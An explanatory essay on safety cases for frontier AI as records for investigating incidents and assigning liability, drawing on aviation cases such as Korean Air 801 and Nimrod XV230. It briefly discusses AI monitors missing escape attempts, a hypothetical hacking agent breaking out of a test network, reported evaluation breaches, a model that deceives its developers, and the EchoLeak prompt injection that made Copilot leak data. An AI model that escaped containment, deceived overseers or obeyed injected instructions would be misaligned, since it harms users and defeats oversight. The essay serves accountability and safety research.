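# Safety cases as a record for investigating AI incidents and deciding liability

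## What a safety case records, and why it is consulted after an accident

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating context. The developer writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, license or deploy the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator then decides. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore installations have used safety cases for decades. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It dates the theory to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic and insisted that engineers set out the safety argument explicitly. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have applied the idea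 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

Most of the literature concerns the decision that a safety case informs, but the document outlasts that decision. If the system later causes harm, the safety case is a dated record of what the developer believed about it, on what grounds and within what limits. Accident investigators, regulators and courts may all want to read that record, but for different purposes. Courts assign liability. In civil aviation, a safety investigation aims to determine what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability, as Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

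### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts and illustrate each with a sketch for an imaginary model. They use the sketch only to show the form, and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

The scope specifies the system version, safeguards, users and setting for which the argument holds. In the sketch, the system is a trillion-parameter network that the developer trained on web text using 10^26 arithmetic operations and then fine-tuned with human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can access it through a programming interface. An AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected usage policy violations to a member of staff. The scope also contains assumptions, which are conditions that the argument takes as given. Here the developer allows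 a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and a further buffer for additional training. Once the model exceeds those buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

The objective is the requirement that the argument has to establish. In the sketch, it is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, and Buhl and colleagues put a number on the term: risk is unacceptable if the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is 10^-7 or higher per year. The developer therefore has to argue that

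P(event with ≥ 1,000 deaths, in one year) < 10^-7,

or less than one chance in ten million each year. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching the system run. One such event would not strictly refute the claim either, though it would make it very hard to believe. A lesser incident, e.g., an intrusion into another company's network that kills nobody, leaves the objective formally untouched. For anyone reading the document after an accident, the claims further down the argument are therefore likely to matter more than the number at the top.

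Those lower claims make up the arguments, which break the objective into parts that together imply it if all are true. The sketch uses an inability argument, namely that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities fall short of a set of red lines. A developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the model reliably refrains from it (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that it will not occur (deference). In each case the system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the reviewer has to check whether the claims are true and whether together they imply the objective.

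Evidence is any observable fact that supports the claims. The sketch lists a report on how the developer identified risks, expert advice on where to set the red lines, evaluation results with the script that produced them, reports from external testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much the system's capabilities could grow with later enhancements.

Buhl and colleagues also describe the safety case as a living document. If a developer estimates that a technique for making a model refuse harmful requests succeeds at a certain rate, it should track the actual rate after deployment and revise the case when the two differ. An investigator therefore has to establish first which version was in force on the day of the incident.

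### How a safety case differs from neighbouring documents

Developers keep or publish several other documents about safety, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Document | Subject | Contents | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in a stated context | Claims, assumptions and evidence, joined in an argument | Finding the claim that the incident contradicts |
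| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier systems | Risk categories, thresholds, promised safeguards | Comparing conduct with company policy |
| System card | One model at launch | Test results, descriptions of safeguards | Establishing what the developer had measured |
| Risk report | One or more models at a given date | An assessment of the risk that remains, with reasons | Establishing how the developer judged the overall risk |
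| Incident log | One event or a series | Actions, tool use, settings, human interventions | Reconstructing what the system did |

A developer could base a safety case on its safety framework, arguing that a model crosses none of the framework's capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues say the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. Without that explanation, evidence that a company followed its own policy does not show that the policy was adequate.

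*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI in machines such as robots, adds safety settings, human interventions and the history of updates and maintenance. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct the sequence of events, but needs the safety case to learn why the developer thought that sequence would not occur.

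### The proposal, and the law it relies on

Buhl and colleagues note that regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they license a facility. They suggest in passing that regulators could also combine safety cases with liability, and use them to "retrospectively assess if a developer was negligent in deploying a certain model". This suggestion covers only regulators and deployment, not courts or training. The broader proposal that investigators and courts should also work from the safety case depends on some basic law.

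Negligence is a failure to take the care that the law expects, where the failure harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers, as experts, likely face a different standard from everyday users. It also says claimants are likely to have difficulty showing that harm was foreseeable, because AI agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer's own written list of dangers and assumptions would be directly relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable.

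Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show a lack of care. A careful safety case is therefore in principle no defence, although it may help to show how the product should have behaved. *Physical AI* notes that the European Union's new product-liability directive includes software. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

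An injured person's lawyers would most likely obtain a confidential safety case through disclosure (called discovery in the United States), the process that requires each side in a lawsuit to hand over documents to the other. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats it as well established in product-liability law that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what the company knew or could have foreseen.

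An investigator, regulator or court with access to a safety case would ask what the developer claimed, which claim failed, and whether it was reasonable to rely on that claim. Suppose someone with a free account uses the imaginary model from the sketch to carry out a type of cyberattack that the developer had said was beyond the model's capabilities.

A safety case records what the developer claimed, including the scope and assumptions as well as the main conclusion. It is useful after an accident because it shows the developer's position before anyone knew the outcome. If someone has preserved the version that was in force at the time, neither the developer nor its accusers can easily rewrite that position afterwards.

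The fault could lie in several places. The evaluation may have understated what the model could do, or the monitoring assistant may have missed the session. Someone may have trained the model past the stated buffer, which would put the incident outside the safety case's scope. The failure would then be that people kept using an expired safety case. Or every claim may have been true but the inference wrong, because the model stayed below the red line but the experts had set that line too high. Each possibility calls for a different repair and suggests that different people were responsible.

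Relying on a claim is reasonable when a careful person with the same information would also have acted on it. If the evaluators used the best available methods and outside testers agreed with them, the board may have relied reasonably on a conclusion that turned out to be wrong. If engineers had already reported that the monitoring assistant was missing violations, the board's reliance was arguably unreasonable. The answer can differ from one person to the next, because a regulator or a business customer who never saw the engineers' report may still have relied on the conclusion reasonably.

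The safety case alone shows only what the developer claimed. Investigators also need logs and technical tests to find the failed claim, and minutes, reviewers' comments and internal messages to judge reliance. Little research shows that the record works as its proponents hope. Habli and colleagues report seven common claims in favour of such documents, one of which is that they offer a practical and robust way to "establish due diligence", or show that proper care was taken. The study that collected these claims drew on a literature review and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Habli and colleagues consider the claims too coarse to study easily. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but acknowledge that such evidence is hard to obtain for any safety method.

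### What developers publish in late 2026

An investigator who went looking for a complete public safety case would, for the most part, find documents that contain some of its parts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May, explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The harms it considers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. The framework does not use the term "safety case", but OpenAI makes a similar commitment to document, for each model, why the risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under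 which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI also commits to a report on each covered model and, where the EU rules apply, to updating it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The argument about any particular model would therefore be in the justification and the model report, so an investigator should ask for those first.

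OpenAI has since adopted the term. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training runs. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted them among the new processes the company had introduced. A safety case kept inside the company is still a record, but outsiders would need a regulator or a court to see it.

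Anthropic made the Risk Report central to its safety framework when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. How far such a report amounts to a safety case depends on whether it argues from evidence to a conclusion about a stated system and setting, and whether it gives the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Anthropic set itself a demanding standard in 2024, when it published outlines of possible arguments and described them as "not full-fledged safety cases". It wrote that a full safety case would include far more detailed assessments and experimental designs and could easily run to hundreds of pages.

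*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case presented as an inability argument and finds that it makes assumptions about oversight. On that reading, it is a control argument. A business that builds the model into its own product without the same oversight therefore has no basis for relying on the conclusion, though the label "inability" would suggest that it could. The paper recommends that developers supply component safety cases, as makers of safety-critical parts in some industries supply manuals stating the assumptions of use. With such a manual, an investigator could tell whether the supplier's claim was false or the customer had used the model outside the stated assumptions.

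The frameworks behind these documents are often too vague to judge a company's conduct against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores predate OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's rewrite, but some similar wording persists. OpenAI's justification for accepting risk draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate".

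### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety assurance and law at the University of York, raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They argue that AI researchers have adopted a model of the safety case that departs from established practice in ways that undercut the reason for borrowing it. Buhl and colleagues, among others, recommend safety cases partly because safety-critical industries use them. If AI researchers don't follow those industries' methods, the precedent no longer supports the recommendation.

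Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that safety cases for AI often start too late. In established practice, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature instead justifies release after development has finished, on the ground that testers could not find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and not merely because it did not crash in tests. If an accident results from a choice of training data or training method, a safety case that starts at deployment will contain no claim about that choice for an investigator to examine.

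They also find claims that rest directly on evidence with no argument in between. Their example is a published template in which test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. If such a system carried out a novel attack, an investigator would know that the claim was false and that the tests had been reassuring, but would have no stated reasoning in which to find the mistake. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", the production of documents that merely confirm a decision. They recommend drawing the argument from continuing risk management, including a hazard log, which is a running list of identified dangers with the status and treatment of each. They point out that such records also show others that the developer took relevant actions at the correct stages, which is close to what a court would want to know.

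The criticism targets the research literature and the approach that developers took from it, but it applies to some more than others. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that begins during development, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, though they find the treatment brief. A departure from established practice also does not prove that the resulting record is worse, because there is little evidence that the established practice works; Habli is a co-author of both papers. The point about gaps is stronger because it does not depend on the track record of other industries. Feakins and colleagues offer their own outline for two dangers: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and one that helps with weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument separates controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attaches evidence to every step, so an investigator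 could at least see at which stage a control was supposed to work.

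## How investigators trace an incident to the claim that failed

If a developer has written out its reasoning in a safety case, an investigator can treat an incident as a test of that reasoning. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight proposed using safety cases this way for safety-critical systems in general in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (2004). They thought existing failure analyses did not always reveal as much as they could about flaws in the safety argument, and developed a framework to guide investigators from a failure to lessons and recommendations.

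Engineers argue that a system is safe, an operator puts it into use, and at some point it fails. If the failure was systemic and not just bad luck, the argument contained a flaw, which investigators should find and repair before anyone relies on the argument again. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues call this loop the enhanced safety-case lifecycle in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*.

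### Five steps from incident to recommendation

Suppose a developer tests AI hacking agents on a closed network. The top claim in its safety case is that the tests pose no unacceptable risk to other companies, and two lower claims support it. The first is that the network has no route to the internet, and the evidence is a network scan from March. The second is that a monitor halts any run in which an agent tries to reach an outside machine, and the evidence is a trial in which the monitor caught 196 of 200 planted attempts. In June, an agent breaks into a stranger's server.

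The investigator starts by recovering the argument as it stood in June. If nobody wrote it down, the investigator has to reconstruct it from design documents, procedures and interviews. The reconstruction is weaker evidence of what the developer believed at the time.

Investigators then test each claim against the incident. The claim that there was no route to the internet was false by June. The monitor's log contains no alert for the run, so the claim that the monitor halts any such run was also false. The trial result may still be sound, because a monitor that catches 98% of attempts will sometimes miss one.

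Finding the flaw takes more work, because a false claim can rest on true evidence. The scan was accurate in March, but in April an engineer connected a server from which agents could download software, and nobody repeated the scan. The developer had assumed, without writing it down, that the network would not change after the scan. For the monitor, the flaw was in the inference, because a trial with four misses did not support the word "any" in the claim.

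The investigator then repairs the argument. A repaired version would include a claim that the network in use matches the one engineers scanned, supported by an automatic comparison before each run. It would also include the monitor's measured catch rate and the reasons that rate is good enough. Some arguments can't be repaired, and then the tests should stop.

Recommendations follow from the repairs, and here they would include a new scan after every change to the network and a named person with the authority to block a run until the scan is done. An investigator who looked only for the immediate cause might recommend disconnecting the download server. That would prevent a repeat of this incident, but the assumption would remain unwritten, and the next engineer to connect something could violate it.

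### Following a challenge up the argument

In a real safety case with hundreds of claims, an investigator needs a way to find everything that a false item affects. Kelly and McDermid devised a method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* for engineers who keep safety cases up to date, and it works equally well after an incident. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches down into the claims that support it, until the branches end in evidence. Assumptions and other context sit beside the claims they apply to.

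Their procedure also has five steps: recognise that something has challenged the safety case, locate the challenged item in the diagram, trace the effects, decide on a remedy, and repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. The rules for tracing effects depend on the item:

- A challenge to a piece of evidence casts doubt on every claim that relies on it, and from there on the claims above.
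- A challenge to a claim affects the claims above it, the items that support it from below, and its relationship to its context.
- A challenge to an assumption affects the claim to which it belongs and everything beneath that claim, because lower claims inherit the context of higher ones.

A false assumption near the top can therefore undermine far more of the safety case than a bad test result at the bottom. The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify what a challenge could affect, and an engineer must then judge what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons whenever someone decides that an item is unaffected. A later investigator could use those notes to see who considered a problem and dismissed it.

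One worked example is the control system of a nuclear reactor, which has to respond in under 5 seconds. Engineers supported that claim with a software analysis, which gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and with tests, in which the slowest response was 2.4 seconds. Someone then discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure is no longer supported, which calls the 5-second claim into question, but the test result still supports that claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers can rerun the analysis on a corrected tool or accept a weaker argument for a while.

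An investigator needs to make the same distinction between a claim that has lost some of its support and a claim that is false. In the hacking example, the route to the internet had been open since April. If the monitor had caught the agent in June, there would have been no victim, but the developer's claim would still have been false and its argument weaker.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the method has limits. The diagram shows only the dependencies that someone drew, so it may miss ways in which two pieces of evidence depend on each other. Two evaluations of an AI model could look like independent support for a claim even though both used the same weak method of drawing out the model's abilities. A challenge can also be hard to notice. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the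 assumption that they heed it becomes false without any change to the equipment. Staff who review alerts from an AI monitor could easily develop the same habit.

### Six ways for the argument to fail

Once investigators have located the fault, they can classify it. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | AI example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | A model scores low on hacking tasks because the test software cut its runs short | Raw evaluation transcripts |
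| Weak inference | A developer concludes that a model cannot plan an attack because it failed 50 set exercises | The argument and the choice of exercises |
| False assumption | Engineers take a test network to be closed, but a download server provides a way out | History of the network's configuration |
| Use outside scope | A customer lets a model that the developer approved for chat control a payment system | Deployment settings and conditions of use |
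| Safeguard not operated as described | Staff switch off a monitor for a week because of false alarms | Change logs and alert records |
| Hazard never listed | A developer considers misuse by users, but not cooperation between copies of an agent | Hazard log and minutes of risk reviews |

One incident can involve several of these failures. Whether most of them occurred is a question of fact that investigators can settle with good records. Weak inference is an exception, because investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the reasoning was sound.

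To help with that judgement, Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies relevant to safety arguments, in eight groups. Several have obvious counterparts in AI. Arguing from ignorance means treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, without showing that anyone searched thoroughly. Fallacious composition means inferring that a whole system is safe because each part is, without considering how the parts interact. Oversimplification means citing results from a model of the system without showing that the model matches the real system, as when a developer relies on a simulated office to predict how an agent will behave in a real one.

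Applying the list still requires judgement. Two of the researchers independently reviewed a safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. One found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four of the 29 distinct findings appeared on both lists. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking a faulty inference after its first few appearances, while the other marked it every time. However, each reviewer also found two cases of ambiguous or misleading language, with no overlap between them. The researchers planned controlled trials to test whether the list improves reviewers' accuracy, but their published support for it consisted of three such reviews.

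They also left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception, because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain any. That assumption may be reasonable for engineers checking a colleague's work, but an investigator who suspects that a company misled its regulator would need other methods.

### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early on its approach to Guam and flew into Nimitz Hill, about 3.3 nautical miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 26 survived. In *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, Greenwell and Knight re-examined the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and concluded that it had missed important lessons about software.

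Several barriers should have prevented the crash. A radio signal, the glideslope, normally guides pilots down to the runway. A cockpit system calls out the altitude, and crew members check one another. Software called the minimum safe altitude warning system alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. None of these has to be perfect, because a crash requires all of them to fail, which is very unlikely if they fail randomly and independently.

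The ground system at Guam originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. It produced so many false alarms that in 1993 local managers and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials prepared new settings, intended to be temporary, that suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles. This left only a ring one nautical mile wide at the outer edge, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

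The new settings took effect in February 1995. That July, an FAA inspector noted the suppressed warnings as an "informational" item and recommended nothing. In April 1996 the FAA installed updated software with the same settings, which were not mentioned in a May 1997 inspection. After the crash, investigators simulated the flight's approach with the suppression removed. The system gave a warning 64 seconds before impact, which the NTSB considered enough time for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to act.

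The NTSB attributed the crash largely to pilot error, but found that the suppression and the FAA's inadequate management of the warning system had contributed. According to Greenwell and Knight, the NTSB did not identify what was wrong with the FAA's quality assurance and made no recommendations to the FAA about the warning system. They trace the problem to the FAA letting 193 sites adjust their own settings with little oversight and no guidance, and without anyone examining how a change affected the overall safety argument. Under the classification above, the safeguard was not operating as described, because nobody was required to compare the settings with the description.

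On its own initiative, the FAA reviewed its warning systems across the country, corrected two with wrong settings and introduced new certification rules. But in January 1998 a Learjet crashed short of a runway in Houston, where the warning system used a minimum altitude of 100 feet instead of 402. Investigators had found the same type of error after a crash at Dulles airport in 1994, and the FAA had reported completing a national review in response. The Houston accident supports Greenwell and Knight's view that the FAA had been correcting individual wrong settings without fixing the process that produced them.

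A written safety case would have made explicit the link between the settings and the safety of an approach. It would have listed the 55-mile radius as context for the claim that the ground system warns controllers about low aircraft. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, the 1993 change would have challenged that claim and then the claim above it, that approaches to Guam were acceptably safe. The glideslope was also out of service on the night of the crash. Anyone who entered that outage in the same argument would have seen that two of the barriers were missing before the captain made any mistake.

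The argument would also have let reviewers question the assumption that the cockpit and ground barriers were independent. The crew largely ignored the cockpit callouts, and Greenwell and Knight suggest this may be because such systems were known to give nuisance messages over Guam. If so, false alarms had weakened the barrier in the cockpit as well as the one on the ground. Still, a safety case would have helped only if someone had consulted it. The inspector in 1995 knew about the suppressed warnings and saw no reason to act.

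Greenwell and Knight found a similar gap in a case where nobody was hurt. In June 1999 two Boeing 747s passed within 600 feet of each other over China after a collision-avoidance unit directed one to climb towards the other. Maintenance work had damaged the unit in two places, corrupting its altitude reading and disabling the component that should have detected the discrepancy. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's three-page report concentrated on maintenance and inspection. Greenwell and Knight thought it should also have questioned a design in which one displaced pin could disable the check. In a safety case, better maintenance would restore the evidence that the check was working, but the claim that the design tolerates such faults would still be false.

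### Incidents that do not refute the claim

An accident does not always mean that the safety case was flawed. Greenwell and colleagues distinguish an event that nobody anticipated, which means that the safety case was defective, from an event that engineers anticipated and judged sufficiently improbable. One improbable event does not refute a probabilistic claim, such as the annual limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, so the investigator has to ask how improbable the whole record would be if the claim were true.

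Anthropic's audit of its own evaluation runs in July 2026 reportedly found three breaches in about 141,000 runs. The example below uses these unconfirmed figures to test two invented claims, so its result is not a judgment of Anthropic.

If each of *n* runs has the same probability *p* of a breach, independently of the others, the expected number of breaches is λ = *np*, and to a close approximation

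P(three or more breaches) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2).

If the safety case claimed at most one breach in 100,000 runs, λ is at most 1.41 and the probability of three or more breaches is at most about 17%. If it claimed at most one in a million, λ is at most 0.141 and the probability falls to about 0.04%. Three breaches are therefore compatible with the weaker claim but strong evidence against the stronger one. The estimated breach rate from this record is about one in 47,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

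The assumption of independence is doubtful, because runs share test environments, software and models. If someone misconfigures an environment, every run in it is at greater risk. Suppose runs come in batches of 1,000, one batch in 10,000 has a misconfigured environment, and 1% of the runs in such a batch lead to a breach. The average breach rate is still one in a million runs. But the probability of three or more breaches in 141 batches is now about 1.4%, more than 30 times the earlier figure, because a single misconfigured batch would probably produce about ten breaches. The record is still evidence against the claim, but much weaker evidence.

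The calculation also depends on why the developer ran the audit. If it began counting because it already knew of one breach, investigators should use the probability of three or more breaches given at least one. If the one-in-a-million claim is true and runs are independent, that probability is about 0.3%, rather than 0.04%. The audit may also miss breaches that left no trace in the logs, which would make the evidence against the claim look weaker than it is.

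A lower-level claim such as "the test network has no route to the internet" avoids these difficulties, because one agent reaching the internet is enough to refute it, whatever the breach rate over 141,000 runs. Developers who state only probabilities make their safety cases harder to refute and less useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Hindsight and causes outside the argument

Investigators know how an incident ended, and this can distort their judgement of people who did not. In a video transcript that Adaptive Capacity Labs published, the speaker lists counterfactual reasoning, or discussing events that never happened, as one of three common traps in accident reports. His example is the NTSB's report on the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in San Francisco. The simulated warning at Guam is open to the same criticism, because it shows that the system would have alerted controllers,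 but not that they would have reached the crew in time or that the crew would have responded.

Investigators read a safety case knowing the outcome, even though it was written beforehand. In an informal review of safety cases for important systems, Greenwell and colleagues found flawed arguments in every one. If nearly all safety cases contain fallacies, finding one after an accident is weak evidence that the flaw contributed. The investigator needs to connect the flaw to the sequence of events. It would also help to give the original argument to reviewers who don't know which claim failed and see whether they identify the same weakness.

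In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave readers accident reports written in three styles and asked them for solutions. The style strongly influenced what readers proposed. A report built around one failed claim may therefore lead readers to propose correcting that claim, even if the organisation has larger problems.

A more fundamental objection is that the method can find only what relates to the argument. Investigators can record that a hazard was never listed, but the argument doesn't help them discover which hazards are missing or why nobody thought of them. Commercial pressure, poor communication between teams and a weak regulator may all contribute to an accident without contradicting any claim in the document.

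Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed an alternative called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she argues that older methods are becoming less effective as systems become more complex, and that engineers should focus on enforcing safe behaviour across the whole system, not only on making components more reliable. *A Safety Management System for Health* (2025) also treats safety as a control problem, because component failures are not the only cause of losses in complex systems.

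With CAST, analysts map everyone and everything that had control over the process, from equipment and operators to managers and regulators. They ask what each was responsible for, what information each had, and why its actions seemed sensible at the time. At Guam, they would ask why false alarms had become so frequent, who could authorise a permanent fix, and why an inspector could treat the loss of a safeguard as mere information. For an AI incident, they would also examine the people who set the launch date and the safety team's staffing, whether or not the safety case mentioned those decisions.

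In a comparison of accident-analysis methods by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), analysts listed the questions they would put to the site after using each method. For CAST, they reported that there were too many to specify, with several dozen unanswered questions about why the accident occurred. Such a broad inquiry probably helps prevent the next accident, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular statement was false and who relied on it, because CAST is designed to explain why people acted as they did and not to single out one failure. An investigation that has to serve both purposes could use CAST to look for causes and then check which of them the safety case should have covered.

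### Records that have to survive

All of these methods depend on records, and software systems do not always keep adequate ones. After an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, investigators had little hope of explaining the accident until search teams recovered the flight recorders in May 2011. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson contrast such recorders with software-intensive systems. They found no consensus, even in commercial aviation, about what those systems must record for investigators. Only some preserved enough to reconstruct the state of the software at the time of an accident.

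*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes in detail the records developers should keep. The activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the software that connects the model to its tools, with timestamps and version identifiers. They should also include the model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a task before acting. Developers should keep change logs for each new version and record the exact model, settings and random seeds, so that investigators can try to recreate the incident. For each tool, they should record what the agent attempted, what credentials it used and how it obtained them, what errors occurred, and the state of the tool before and after.

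EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why this level of detail matters. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a genuine request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. In a safety case, the first would be a failed claim about detection and the second a failed claim about refusal, and they would need different repairs. Reasoning traces might settle the question, but investigators would need to interpret them with some caution because a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

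Logs may be deleted before investigators ask for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A breach discovered after two months could therefore be impossible to reconstruct. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an incident needs investigation, and storing logs for longer from the start when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Customers' privacy is a good reason to delete some records, but it hardly applies to a developer's own test runs.

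Investigators also need every approved version of the safety case, with the configuration and safeguard settings it applied to, so that they can match the logs to the claims in force at the time. At Guam, investigators could date the loss of the safeguard to 1995, two years before the crash, because they had the history of the settings. AI developers have some reason to hesitate to keep such a history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents fully and sharing what they find.

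## The Nimrod XV230 review: who relied on the safety case, and whether they should have

After the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, British investigators had to test a safety case against an accident with little physical evidence. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops in southern Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what happened next. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. They sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire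 had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Enemy presence cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry nevertheless concluded that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The Defence Secretary commissioned a wider review from Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his terms of reference, which covered the aircraft's safety case and "where responsibility lies for any failures". A civil air-accident investigation would not have addressed responsibility. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the inquiry took some 20 months, studied many thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. *The Nimrod Review* appeared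 on 28 October 2009.

### How three organisations made the safety case

The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design decisions made long before the safety case. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between the engines. British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack, part of the cooling system, in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, fuel could touch pipes at around 400 degrees.

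Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, had already started the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and carried out the first two phases. Its customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, carried out the third. This team was the unit of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) that supported the aircraft in service. QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, acted as independent adviser. The work ended in 2005, and Aerossurance puts its cost at £400,000.

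BAE Systems was therefore assessing design choices that it had inherited or made. A company in that position knows the aircraft better than anyone else, but it also has reasons to believe the design is sound. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have offered a different view. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

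In the same speech he calls the safety case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers. But according to his own executive summary, the MOD team made the final decisions about the hazards BAE Systems had left unresolved. The difference affects who was responsible for the claim that turned out to be false.

### Hazard H73

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them remained, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no agreed risk rating. At least one hazard was in both groups, so the share that was open, unclassified or both was at least 40% but less than 70%. Many of the entries contained only a vague recommendation that someone should do further work.

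H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct, was the hazard known to belong to both groups. BAE Systems had identified the danger that later destroyed XV230 and given it a number, but had not properly assessed it. In the classification of failed claims, this was a weak inference, not an unlisted hazard. A list with so many gaps could not support the conclusion that the aircraft was acceptably safe, however good the finished entries were.

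Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking coupling. He thought damage from a failed duct was much less likely. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, so the finding about H73 holds whichever source is correct.

The MOD team then took over the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". From that point the safety case contained a definite but wrong claim about the duct, and the claim was the MOD's, not BAE Systems'. The team also had new evidence, because the conditioning-pack duct on another Nimrod, XV227, had ruptured in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". An engineer following Kelly and McDermid's maintenance procedure would have traced the rupture to H73 and asked whether any rating of that hazard was still valid.

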